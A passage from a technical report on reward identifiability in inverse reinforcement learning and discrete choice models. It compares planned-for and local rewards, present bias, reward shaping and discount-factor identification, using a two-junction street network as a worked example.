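l(s,a) = log π(a|s) − log q(a|s) + k(s)

Here k(s) is any number that is the same for all actions in state s, so it cancels when the traveller compares them. The formula works for any g, so an analyst can make up a global reward, solve the soft Bellman equation for V, compute q, and obtain a local reward that reproduces the observed choices exactly.

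For example, an analyst might believe that the traveller plans to avoid x, and set the global reward on x to −log 3. Then V(A) = log(4/3), and q gives A a probability of 4/7 and x a probability of 1/4. To match the observed choices, the analyst needs a local reward of log 9 on x, which raises the odds of x against y from 1:3 to 3:1, and a local reward of log 1.5 on the street to A, which raises the odds of A against B from 4:3 to 2:1. The choice probabilities are again 2/3 and 3/4, so they don't reveal even the sign of the reward that the traveller planned for on x.

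The two rewards together have 2|S||A| unknowns, and the policy gives |S|(|A| − 1) independent constraints. This leaves |S|(|A| + 1) free dimensions, compared with |S| when the demonstrator plans for all of the reward. The global reward accounts for |S||A| of the free dimensions, and the constants k(s) account for the other |S|.

Fixing the global and local rewards of one anchor action in every state removes 2|S| free dimensions and leaves |S|(|A| − 1), which is also the number of independent probabilities in the data. The analyst therefore still has only half the information needed. In the two-junction network, the five streets have ten unknown rewards, but there are only two independent probabilities. Fixing both rewards on one street at each of the three junctions removes six of the eight free dimensions and leaves two. Any g that satisfies its anchor then fits the data with exactly one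 l. If the planning scale μ_G is also unknown, the local reward can compensate for any value of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a similar conclusion from much weaker assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour under some planner, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. They also pair a greedy planner, which considers only immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The counterpart in Oyama's model has log π as the local reward and a global reward that makes every state worth the same and all actions equally likely under q. Everything the demonstrator does then appears to be a response to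 local reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, so it is not very surprising that every reward fits. In Oyama's model, the analyst knows much about the planner, including the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the exact equation for V. The only thing the analyst doesn't know is which part of the reward entered that equation, and this is enough to make every global reward fit.

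Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not help in their setting, because degenerate explanations such as the greedy planner are among the simplest. They conclude that the analyst needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be inferred from observation.

### A planner who makes the same choices

The same choices also have an explanation with no local reward at all. Let

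D(s) = log Σₐ q(a|s) exp l(s,a)

This is the logarithm of the denominator in the formula for π. Substituting the definition of q into that formula gives

log π(a|s) = g(s,a) + l(s,a) − D(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

which is the ordinary logit rule for an agent with reward g(s,a) + l(s,a) − D(s). When γ is below 1, the theorem of Cao and colleagues implies that an agent who plans with the whole of this reward has the same value function and the same policy as Oyama's traveller, and that no other fully planned-for reward gives both. For a trip that ends, the same follows from working backwards from the destination.

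When the traveller has reached a junction and seen the local features, but not yet any shocks, the position is worth V(s) + D(s). D(s) is the amount by which the junction turns out better or worse than planned. Subtracting it from every action removes this surprise and keeps the differences between the actions. For small local rewards, D(s) is close to the average of l under q, so the correction roughly recentres the local reward on zero in each state. If all the streets out of a junction are equally leafy, l equals D(s) for every street, and the trees have no effect on the observed choices.

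In the two-junction network, D(A) = log(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) = log 2. The equivalent planner's reward is log 3 − log 2 = log 1.5 on x and −log 2 on y. The value of A is log(1.5 + 0.5) = log 2, so the planner goes to A with probability 2/3 and then takes x with probability 3/4, as does the traveller who did not know about the trees.

Potential shaping can move the reward of −log 2 on y, which may look contrived, to the street into A. Adding log 2 to the reward on both streets out of A and subtracting log 2 from the reward on the street into A leaves the planner's behaviour unchanged. The reward is then log 3 on x, zero on y and −log 2 on the street to A. This describes someone who has known about the trees all along and finds the street to A unpleasant, perhaps because it is steep or noisy.

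Discounting can also produce the same choices. A traveller with γ = ½ who plans for the trees values A at log 4, but discounting halves this to log 2 at the first junction.

| Explanation | Reward | γ | Heads for A | Takes x from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees seen only from A | log 3 on x, local | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Recentred reward, planned for | log 1.5 on x, −log 2 on y | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Trees planned for, unpleasant street to A | log 3 on x, −log 2 on the street to A | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
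| Trees planned for, future discounted | log 3 on x | ½ | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Trees planned for, no discounting | log 3 on x | 1 | 4/5 | 3/4 |

Simplicity is also no basis for choosing between the local-tree account and the discounting account, because each needs one non-zero reward and one departure from the standard undiscounted planner.

All but the last of these explanations fit the choice probabilities perfectly, so goodness of fit cannot show that a reward was local. Comparing fit is informative only if the analyst restricts the reward beforehand, for instance by making it depend on a few measured features with the same weights everywhere. The recentred reward usually violates such a restriction, because D(s) depends on all the streets at a junction, not just on the features of one street. Oyama's comparisons, on simulated travellers and on pedestrians in Yokohama, rely on such restrictions.

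The recentred reward also accounts for the five routes. Without discounting, the path formula of recursive logit gives a route the probability

exp{ total of g + l − D along the route − V(start) }

so two routes with the same total of g + l can differ in popularity if they pass through junctions with different values of D. The formula fails when travel times are random. Yu and colleagues find that the values of neighbouring links then no longer cancel, because the traveller chooses according to an average over the conditions that might come next and then meets only one of them.

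D also measures the difference between a local reward and one that the traveller allows for on average, like the street market known to come on half of all days. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, apply the same averaging to street costs that the traveller learns only at each junction. If Oyama's traveller did this for local rewards, the equation for V(s) would have an extra term, the average of D(s). For trees that were in blossom on half of all days and worth log 3 only on those days, the average of D(A) would be ½ log 2, and the traveller would head for A 74 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent without the extra term.

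### Present bias as a local reward

Oyama distinguishes local perception from discounting. A traveller who discounts heavily gives less weight to everything ahead, including the length of the remaining route, whereas one with local perception may care fully about that length and overlook only the trees ahead. The two therefore lead to different choices on a trip with many junctions if the rewards stay the same. If the analyst can also change the rewards, any discount factor will fit the observed choices.

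Naive present bias is closer to the model. A person with this bias gives extra weight to the present and wrongly expects to be free of the bias later. Such a person computes V from the whole reward r, as an unbiased planner would, but multiplies the continuation value by a number β below 1 when it is time to act:

π(a|s) is proportional to exp{ r(s,a) + βγ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

Setting g = r and l(s,a) = −(1 − β)γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) turns this into Oyama's choice rule, so naive present bias is a special case of a local reward. The person doesn't plan for the impatience they will feel again at every junction, just as the traveller doesn't plan for the trees. In the two-junction network, setting β = ½ and including the trees in the plan gives 2/3 and 3/4 again.

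Economists studying present bias have met the same obstacles to identification. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, allows in principle for people who partly underestimate their own bias, but then assumes that they know it exactly. The degree of underestimation depends on the choices people expect to make later, which do not appear in the data. These expected choices are the counterpart of q, which an analyst would need to calculate the local reward from π.

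Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a person who must finish a task, such as a tax return, before a deadline. Each day the net benefit of doing it is a new draw from the same unknown distribution. The analyst knows the exact probability that the person will finish on each day, given that the task is still undone. Heidhues and Strack prove that if this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, the pattern is consistent with any discount factor and any degree of present bias, given a suitable distribution of benefits. This holds for people who know their bias exactly and for people who are entirely unaware of it. A person with no bias can therefore produce the same rush before the deadline as a procrastinator, because it is sensible, until time runs out, to wait for a day when the task is less trouble.

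The problem arises in Heidhues and Strack's model because it leaves the distribution of the random benefits open. Oyama's model fixes the distribution of the shocks, and the problem arises there because the rewards are left open. Assuming a distribution for the benefits does not reliably solve the problem, because a wrong assumption can bias the estimate of β. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person has no present bias (β = 1) and the benefits follow a uniform distribution. An analyst who knows the correct mean, variance and discount factor, but assumes a normal, log-normal, logistic or extreme value distribution, estimates β to be between 0.56 and 0.82.

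Heidhues and Strack also ask what the analyst could learn from the person's willingness to pay to keep the option of doing the task later. With enough periods, the analyst can use it to determine present bias quite closely. Willingness to pay would not distinguish Oyama's traveller from the equivalent planner, because they have the same value function and so would pay the same amount at the first junction to be taken to A instead of B.

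At the first junction, however, the traveller who doesn't know about the trees expects to take x from A half of the time, whereas the equivalent planner expects to take it three quarters of the time. Asking people what they intend to do could therefore help, but a change of plan is weak evidence by itself, because someone who intended to take y and then took x may just have had a favourable shock for x. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) shows that, for a broad class of preferences, revised choices rule out consistent planning only if people's later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of their earlier one, which researchers rarely observe. In the example, the gap between one half and three quarters distinguishes the two only because the logit model fixes the distribution of the shocks.

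### Shaping the global part and shaping the local part

When the demonstrator plans with the whole reward, adding a shaping term Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) doesn't change the policy π. Adding it to the global reward of Oyama's traveller doesn't change π either, because q stays the same and π depends only on q and l.

Adding a shaping term to the local reward leaves V unchanged. The part Φ(s) still cancels because it is the same for every action in the state, but nothing offsets the part −γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′). This second part lowers the odds of actions that lead to states with a high Φ. Behaviour therefore changes unless all the actions in each state lead to the same expected Φ.

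The two-junction network is an example, with Φ(A) = log 2 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The shaping term adds log 2 to both streets out of A and subtracts log 2 from the street into A. The table gives the probability of heading for A, which is 2/3 before any change. The probability of taking x from A stays at 3/4 throughout.

| Change | Made to the global reward | Made to the local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add log 2 to both x and y | 4/5 | 2/3 |
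| Subtract log 2 from the street to A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both, which is the shaping term | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Adding the same bonus to every street out of a junction attracts a traveller to that junction only if they anticipate the bonus. It therefore doesn't affect their choices if it is part of the local reward, but it can if it is part of the global reward. The reverse is true of a shaping term, which can change choices only when it is added to the local reward. Two total rewards that differ by shaping therefore lead to the same choices only if the whole difference is in the global part.

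In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues proved the original guarantee for shaping only for agents who maximise their total reward. It therefore does not cover a traveller who leaves part of the reward out of the plan. For the agents it does cover, shaping and rescaling are the only kinds of change to the reward that preserve the best policy in every environment.

If the analyst knew g only up to a shaping term, they would still know q exactly, and the formula for l would give the local reward up to one constant per state. The usual ambiguity about the planned-for reward would therefore not affect differences in local reward between actions in the same state.

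In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that which reward changes are harmless also depends on how an agent weighs the future. In their example, an agent gets a reward of −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 one step after that. The agent divides a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home. Skalse and Abate call an agent naive if it takes the first step of the plan that is best from where it stands, without considering that it may abandon the plan later.

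They prove that the choices of a naive agent with logit noise determine the reward up to what they call naive potential shaping, which is any change in the reward that shifts the agent's valuation of all actions in a state by the same amount. Such changes always exist when every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, and one can compute them by working backwards from the end. In general they have no simple formula, and they depend on the environment and on how the agent discounts. Ordinary shaping is not, in general, one of them. For example, when the traveller with β = ½ plans for the trees, adding the shaping term from the table reduces the probability of heading for A from 67 to 59 percent.

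An analyst who uses the wrong model of planning will therefore treat some rewards as equivalent when the demonstrator would act differently under them. Some difficulties remain even with the correct model. Skalse and Abate find that, in nearly every environment where episodes end, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but different behaviour in a second agent that weighs the next step differently. So even a complete record of a naive person's choices would not be enough to work out what a consistent planner with the same reward would do.

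## Proofs that use measured features and restrictions on the reward

The results so far let every action in every state have its own global and local rewards. Applied researchers seldom need that much freedom. An analyst of walking routes usually measures a few features of each street, such as its length and greenery, and assumes that a metre of length or a row of trees is worth the same everywhere. Oyama gives the global and local rewards separate coefficients on such features and estimates both from observed routes, with no record of what the walkers had planned.

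### Features in view and features ahead

Let f(s,a) be the list of measured features of action a in state s. The global reward is b_G·f(s,a) and the local reward is b_L·f(s,a), where the dot means multiplying each feature by its coefficient and adding up. The log odds of two actions a and a′ are then

log[π(a|s)/π(a′|s)] = (b_G + b_L)·[f(s,a) − f(s,a′)] + γ Σₛ′ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a′)] V(s′)

The first term covers the streets in view, where the traveller responds to trees with the sum of the two coefficients. The second covers everything beyond them and depends only on b_G, through V. So if trees half a kilometre away affect a turn as much as the planning model predicts from the response to trees in view, the traveller was planning for trees. If the distant trees have no effect, the response to trees in view was local.

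To make this precise, let F(s) be the discounted total of each feature that the traveller expects to meet from s onwards:

F(s) = Σₐ q(a|s) [ f(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) F(s′) ]

Differentiating the soft Bellman equation shows that a small increase in b_G raises V(s) at the rate F(s). Each combination of a state and a pair of actions gives one row of numbers, which contains the difference in features between the two actions, followed by γ times the difference in the expected F of the next state. With K features, each row has 2K entries.

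The rank condition requires that none of the 2K columns is a weighted sum of the others. If it holds, any small change in the coefficients changes at least one choice probability, so the analyst can distinguish the true coefficients from any others close to them.

The condition fails if trees grow only on the last street before each destination and every route has the same number of them, because the number of trees ahead then never differs between two turns. It also fails if green streets always lead to more green streets in a fixed proportion, because the number of trees in view and the number ahead then vary together. An analyst who adds a separate coefficient for every street to account for unmeasured features returns to the unrestricted model.

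*Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Chou, Ridder and Shi, 2025) proves a stronger result for a demonstrator who plans with the whole reward. If the reward is linear in measured features, and a further assumption holds about the value remaining when the record ends, the coefficients solve a system of linear equations. The solution is unique under a rank condition that the analyst can test, and no anchor action is needed. The condition was easy to satisfy in the paper's simulations.

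The equations are linear there because a consistent planner expects to choose later as people are observed to choose, so the analyst can compute the expected features from the data before knowing any coefficient. Oyama's traveller instead expects to follow q, which is unobserved and depends on b_G. The equations are then no longer linear, and the rank condition rules out only other parameter values that are nearby.

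A value of b_G far from the true one can still fit the observed choices. Suppose junction A offers one street with two rows of trees and one with none, while both streets out of junction B have a single row. With no other rewards and no discounting, the odds of heading for A rather than B are [exp(2b_G) + 1] / [2 exp(b_G)], which equals 5/3 whether b_G is log 3 or −log 3. A traveller who plans to seek out trees and one who plans to avoid them both prefer A, because each finds a better street there than at B. The choices at A reveal only the sum of the coefficients, so determining the sign of b_G requires data from another junction.

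### The two-junction network again

In the simpler network used earlier, only street x has trees, which now have the coefficients b_G and b_L. The odds of choosing x over y at A are exp(b_G + b_L), and the odds of heading for A rather than B at the first junction are exp(b_G) + 1. If the odds at A are three to one, b_G + b_L equals log 3, and the odds at the first junction determine how that sum is divided between the two coefficients.

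| Odds of A against B | b_G | b_L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | log 3 = 1.10 |
| 3 | log 2 = 0.69 | log 1.5 = 0.41 |
| 4 | log 3 = 1.10 | 0 |

Odds above 4 would make b_L negative, as for a traveller who overestimates how much they will enjoy the trees. Odds of 1 or less would fit no value of b_G, so data can contradict the restricted model but not the unrestricted one. In a network this small, separating the local and global parts doesn't require an enormous sample. With 1,000 travellers and true odds of 2, the standard error of b_G is about 0.13, while b_G differs by 1.10 between trees that are wholly local and trees that are wholly planned for.

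All of this depends on knowing that the street into A has no reward of its own. If it has an unknown reward k, the odds at the first junction become exp(k) × [exp(b_G) + 1], and the odds alone can't determine both k and b_G. For example, odds of 2 fit both local trees with k = 0 and fully planned-for trees with k = −log 2, the unpleasant street in the earlier table.

A twin junction solves the problem. Suppose that travellers elsewhere in the city face the same choice, with the same kind of street leading to a junction like A, except that neither street beyond it has trees. The odds of heading for the twin are 2 exp(k). Dividing the odds for A by the odds for the twin removes k and leaves [exp(b_G) + 1]/2. If the odds are 2 for both junctions, the ratio is 1 and b_G is zero. If the odds are 2 for A and 1 for the twin, the ratio is 2, so b_G is log 3 and travellers were planning for the trees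 when they chose whether to head for A.

The weak point is the assumption that the two approach streets are equally pleasant. If planners put trees in neighbourhoods that were already attractive, k is higher on the way to A than on the way to the twin, and the analyst will credit travellers with foresight they did not have.

### Exclusion restrictions and the discount factor

The twin junction relies on what economists call an exclusion restriction, the assumption that something changes an action's continuation value but not its current reward. Economists have studied such restrictions mainly to measure how much people care about the future. This report has so far taken the discount factor as known, but choices alone cannot determine it, just as they cannot determine the local reward. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, trace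 this result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar.

The manager who replaces 5 percent of low-mileage engines and 50 percent of high-mileage ones is a simple case. If the reward for replacing an engine is set to zero, the reward for keeping it is the log odds of keeping it plus 2.30γ. If the manager ignores the future (γ = 0), the rewards for keeping an engine are 2.94 at low mileage and 0 at high mileage. If γ is 0.9, they are 5.02 and 2.07. Every discount factor in between also fits the manager's choices, with its own pair of rewards. If an analyst knew from the accounts that keeping a low-mileage engine is worth 5.02, that one fact would be enough to conclude that γ is 0.9.

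An exclusion restriction replaces such a fact with a comparison. Suppose action a has the same reward in states s₁ and s₂. Let Λ(s) be the log odds of a against the anchor in state s, and let C(s) be the difference between the expected values of the next state under a and under the anchor. Subtracting the anchor formula for one state from the formula for the other gives

Λ(s₁) − Λ(s₂) = γ [C(s₁) − C(s₂)]

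The choice probabilities give the left side directly. The anchor equation gives the values inside C from the data and γ alone, so the discount factor γ is the only unknown.

In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, drivers collect points for buying petrol and exchange them for gifts at certain thresholds. If a full tank is worth the same to drivers however many points they have, then those who buy more often close to a threshold must do so because they are looking ahead.

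The equation has one unknown, γ, but it can have more than one solution because C also changes with γ. A person who cares little about a large future difference may behave like one who cares a great deal about a small one. In Abbring and Daljord's numerical example, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both satisfy the restriction exactly. They prove that the number of solutions is finite, leaving aside values of γ very close to 1 and cases where the comparison carries no information.

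For problems such as engine replacement, in which the anchor action always leads back to the same situation, the equation is linear in γ, so it has a single solution if the two states offer different prospects. Magnac and Thesmar had also proved that the solution is unique, but their restriction applies to a "current value" that already includes part of the future value. Abbring and Daljord point out that applied researchers often cite that theorem for ordinary exclusion restrictions, which it does not cover.

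The restriction also makes the model testable, because the equation may have no solution for the discount factor. An analyst with several restrictions can check whether the same discount factor satisfies all of them.

Weaker assumptions can rule out some of the remaining solutions. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) use properties that economists often assume anyway, such as that a payoff rises with some variable or rises at a decreasing rate. Each property gives an equation or inequality that the discount factor must satisfy.

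Assumptions about the signs of rewards can limit the split between global and local reward in the same way. In the two-junction network, with odds of 2 at the first junction and 3 at A, an analyst might assume only that nobody dislikes trees, either in planning or on the spot. Then b_G lies between 0 and log 3, and the unknown reward of the street into A lies between −log 2 and 0. Every degree of foresight is still possible. If the analyst also knows that the street into A is not unpleasant, b_G must be 0.

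The twin-junction argument is weaker if the analyst does not know the discount factor γ, because the log of the ratio of odds becomes γ × log{[exp(b_G) + 1]/2}. Travellers may then respond weakly to distant trees because they overlook them or because they discount everything. A feature that people certainly plan for, such as distance, can distinguish these explanations. Discounting weakens the response to both distance and trees ahead, whereas a local reward for trees does not change the response to distance.

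### Present bias as an equal split of every feature

The same reasoning applies to naive present bias, which the previous section wrote as a local reward that depends on continuation values. Oyama's general model, with its separate planning scale μ_G, allows a simpler version. A person with reward r and present-bias factor β computes a later value W from the ordinary soft Bellman equation, using the whole of r, and multiplies the continuation value by β when choosing. Now define V = βW. Multiplying the equation for W by β gives

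V(s) = β log Σₐ exp{ (1/β) [ βr(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] }

This is Oyama's equation for the global value function with g = βr and μ_G = 1/β. If the rest of the reward is local, l = (1 − β)r, then g + l = r and the choice rule is also the same. A naive present-biased person is therefore equivalent to a traveller for whom a share β of every reward is global and the rest is local. A present-biased person gives less weight to future shocks as well as future rewards, so the equivalence also requires raising μ_G to 1/β, which shrinks the shocks in the plan to β times their usual size.

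With measured features, an analyst can test present bias against selective perception. Present bias requires the ratio b_G/(b_G + b_L) to be the same for trees, distance, crossings and every other feature that matters, and the planning scale to be the inverse of that ratio. A walker who plans fully for distance and not at all for trees has a ratio of 1 for distance and 0 for trees, which no single β can produce.

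Fixing the planning scale at 1 can hide the difference. For example, a traveller with β = ½ who plans for trees worth log 3 has odds of √4 = 2 at the first junction and 3 at A. An analyst who assumes a scale of 1 will conclude from the table above that the trees are purely local. The analyst can detect this mistake at the twin junction if the approach streets have no reward of their own. The odds of heading for a junction with two plain streets are √2, or about 1.41, for the present-biased traveller and 2 for a traveller with local trees and no bias.

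### What economists have proved about present-biased people

The best-known attempt to identify present bias from choices is a 2015 paper by Hanming Fang and Yang Wang. Their model allows people to be partly naive, so it has three unknown numbers besides the rewards: the discount factor, the true present-bias factor, and the present-bias factor that people expect to have later. Fang and Wang claimed that exclusion restrictions identify all of them for almost every data set the model can generate.

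*A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) shows that Fang and Wang's claim is empty. Their proof relies on having more equations than unknowns, so the data sets that satisfy all the equations together have measure zero, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. The theorem they used allows exceptions on any set of measure zero, so its conclusion could fail for all of these data sets, which are the only ones that matter.

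One example in the comment has three observed numbers, each equal to the sum of the same two unknowns. Although there are more equations than unknowns, the data determine only the sum. Global and local reward can be impossible to separate for the same reason. If every junction an analyst observes leads straight to the destination, the analyst can learn b_G + b_L but not b_G, however many junctions there are.

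The comment refutes the proof but leaves open whether the model is identified. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, think it may be. Their theorems cover sophisticated people, who know they will be biased later. Without restrictions, every pair of a discount factor and a present-bias factor fits the choices, each with its own reward. With two suitable exclusion restrictions, only a finite number of pairs remain, and the number of time periods or states limits how many.

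Tsubota, also for sophisticated people, obtains a single answer from choices that change as a known end approaches while the rewards stay the same.

These proofs do not extend easily to naive people, because the analyst does not observe the choices they expect to make later. An argument still works for fully naive people if they choose at least three times, their rewards stay constant, and there is an anchor action. The last choice has no future, so the analyst can compute the rewards from its log odds. At the second-to-last choice, the part of the log odds that the rewards do not explain gives the product βγ.

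At the choice before that, the person expects to make a later decision without bias, weighting what follows it by γ alone. This gives an equation in which γ is the only unknown, and β then follows from the product. Each step needs actions that lead to different prospects, and the last equation may have several solutions. Abbring and colleagues credit Mahajan and co-authors with proving that the answer is unique for partly naive people in a three-period model, under a particular set of exclusion restrictions.

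A unique answer may still be hard to estimate. Abbring and colleagues simulate a three-period model known to be identified, and their estimates are precise for the product of the two factors but not for each factor alone, because the two enter the equations in nearly the same way. They suggest looking instead for people who pay to restrict their own later options. Such payments are evidence of a bias that people foresee. A naive person has no reason to make them, and neither does Oyama's traveller, who expects to follow the plan.

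If β and the discount factor are known, the global and local parts are fixed shares of one reward. There are then |S||A| unknowns, the usual number, instead of twice as many, and |S| of them remain free, as with a consistent planner. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorem on naive agents, whose way of planning corresponds to a very large planning scale. They prove a matching result for sophisticated agents. Neither theorem helps when the share of the reward that is planned for differs between features and is what we are trying to learn.

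### Rewards that depend only on the state

Machine-learning researchers often have no measured features, only images or sensor readings, and restrict the reward in other ways. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to make moves that the classifier cannot distinguish. The classifier gives each move from s to s′ a score of the form

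u(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here u is meant to be the reward and h a shaping potential. The hope is that h will absorb the ambiguity, so that u remains valid in new environments.

Kang sets out when this works. If training reaches its ideal end point, the score equals log π(a|s), which is only the log of the policy again. Splitting it into u and h gives the true reward, up to a constant, if four further conditions hold:

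- The true reward and u depend on the state alone.
- Each action leads to a certain next state.
- The agent can arrive at every state from some other state or from itself.
- The states form one connected group when two of them are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same place.

Under these conditions, h equals the value function up to a constant. Without the first condition, the whole family of shaped rewards is possible again. If transitions are random, the environment must also be varied enough that a potential is still detectable after averaging over the transitions. In 2021, Kim and colleagues studied which environments allow a reward to be identified.

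Applied literally, the first condition removes a local reward from view altogether, because a local reward shared by every action in a state affects no choice. The condition is more useful if the reward belongs to the street that the traveller enters. Write G(s′) and L(s′) for the global and local reward of entering street s′, and let

M(s′) = G(s′) + L(s′) + γV(s′)

The log odds of choosing one street over another at a junction equal the difference between their M values, so in a connected network the choices determine M up to a constant. For a traveller who plans with the whole reward, L is zero and V(s) is the log of the sum of exp M(s′) over the streets s′ leading out of s. We can then compute G as M − γV, so the restriction removes the shaping problem.

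This restriction does not help separate local from global reward. The analyst can still choose any G, solve the soft Bellman equation for V, and set L = M − G − γV. The result fits the choices exactly, as it did in the unrestricted model. The restriction does imply that the odds between two streets must be the same at every junction where both are available, which can be tested. But a traveller with a local reward and one who plans for everything can both satisfy this condition, so the test does not distinguish them.

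Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning would give no warning either. Its score can reproduce such a traveller's choices perfectly, with

u(s) = [G(s) + L(s)]/γ − D(s)

where D(s) is the amount by which the junction at the end of street s turns out better than planned. This is essentially the recentred reward of the consistent planner from the previous section. A street that leads to unexpectedly pleasant streets would look unpleasant itself, and an analyst who used u to predict behaviour on a rebuilt network would carry that error along.

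### Sparse rewards

Another way to choose among the many rewards that fit is to prefer a simple one. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose rewards may change from one time step to the next. They start from the complete set of rewards that explain a policy and look for the one that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, extending each interval for as long as a constant reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this minimizes the number of changes. A second method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible.

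Both methods start from a set that contains only rewards the agent plans for, so they search over value functions and leave out any local part. If applied to the choices of a traveller with a local reward, they would return a planned-for reward that fits those choices, using as many changes or features as the fit requires.

An analyst could extend the idea by looking for the global and local rewards with the fewest non-zero entries in total. In the two-junction network without discounting, this works if the true rewards are simple. When the odds are 2 at the first junction and 3 at A, a single local reward explains them, whereas global rewards alone need at least two non-zero entries. When the odds at the first junction are 4 and those at A are still 3, the only explanation with one entry is a global reward of log 3 on street x. But if travellers plan for the trees and also dislike a steep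 street into A, the odds can again be 2 and 3, and the search will return a single local reward, wrongly implying that travellers did not plan for the trees.

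## Proofs that compare destinations, environments and planning horizons

An analyst can avoid assuming a form for the reward by comparing choices made under different conditions. If the same reward guides all the choices, the analyst can rule out the many rewards that fit one set but not another. In the engine example, two rewards fitted the same manager's choices but gave different predictions for a more durable engine. Once the manager switches to that engine, the analyst can see which prediction is right.

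### Two environments or two discount factors

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two demonstrators have the same reward r and plan with all of it, but they have different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, or different transition probabilities, P₁ and P₂. The formula from Theorem 1 gives the reward from either policy and its value function, so the two results must agree for every state and action:

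log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ P₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ P₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′)

The analyst knows everything here except V₁ and V₂. That makes |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w₁ and w₂ for which

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ P₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ P₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′)

Suitable constants always satisfy this, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change any choice. Cao and colleagues call the pair of problems value-distinguishing if at least one of w₁ and w₂ is constant in every solution. They show in Theorem 2 that the analyst then either finds the reward up to an added constant or finds no reward that fits both policies. If no reward fits, either the demonstrators have different rewards or they do not plan as the model assumes.

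A second environment can remove the shaping ambiguity because the shaping term contains γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′), which depends on γ and P. Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment only if this term is recalculated whenever γ or P changes. The theorem instead keeps the reward r(s,a) fixed, so a shaped reward made for one environment is usually wrong in another. Closing a street in the walker's network would not remove the ambiguity, because every remaining street still leads to the same corner and the same shaped reward fits before and after.

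In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) derive a test from the definition. They write the equations as a matrix with 2|S| columns and prove that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so an analyst can run the test before collecting any data on choices.

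Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can easily change a rank calculated from them. Rolland and colleagues therefore show that if each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the rank condition holds as long as the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. Even when the condition holds exactly, a singular value close to zero means that small errors in the policies cause large errors in the reward.

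The condition is simpler when the demonstrators share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. The equation for w₁ and w₂ becomes

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [γ₁w₁(s′) − γ₂w₂(s′)]

The left side is the same for every action, so the right side must be too. The reward is identified, up to a constant, if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next state never depends on the action. The engine example meets this condition because keeping an engine leads to high mileage and replacing it leads to low mileage. A second manager with the same reward who ignored the future (γ = 0) would replace 11 percent of high-mileage engines if replacement is worth 0 at any mileage, and 2 percent if it is worth −2 at high mileage.

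Comparing patient and impatient walkers does not fully identify the reward when the walk is endless and the street grid is perfectly rectangular. If the corners are coloured like a chessboard, every street joins a black corner to a white one, so the next corner's colour is the same whichever street the walker takes. A bonus for leaving each black corner, with an equal penalty for leaving each white one, therefore has no effect on any walker's choices, however patient the walker is.

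Rolland and colleagues point out that the condition for two discount factors is the same as the condition for identifying a reward that depends only on the state. When an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, the states must therefore form the connected group described earlier. In a grid of two-way streets, one diagonal street that creates a triangular block is enough to connect the two colours.

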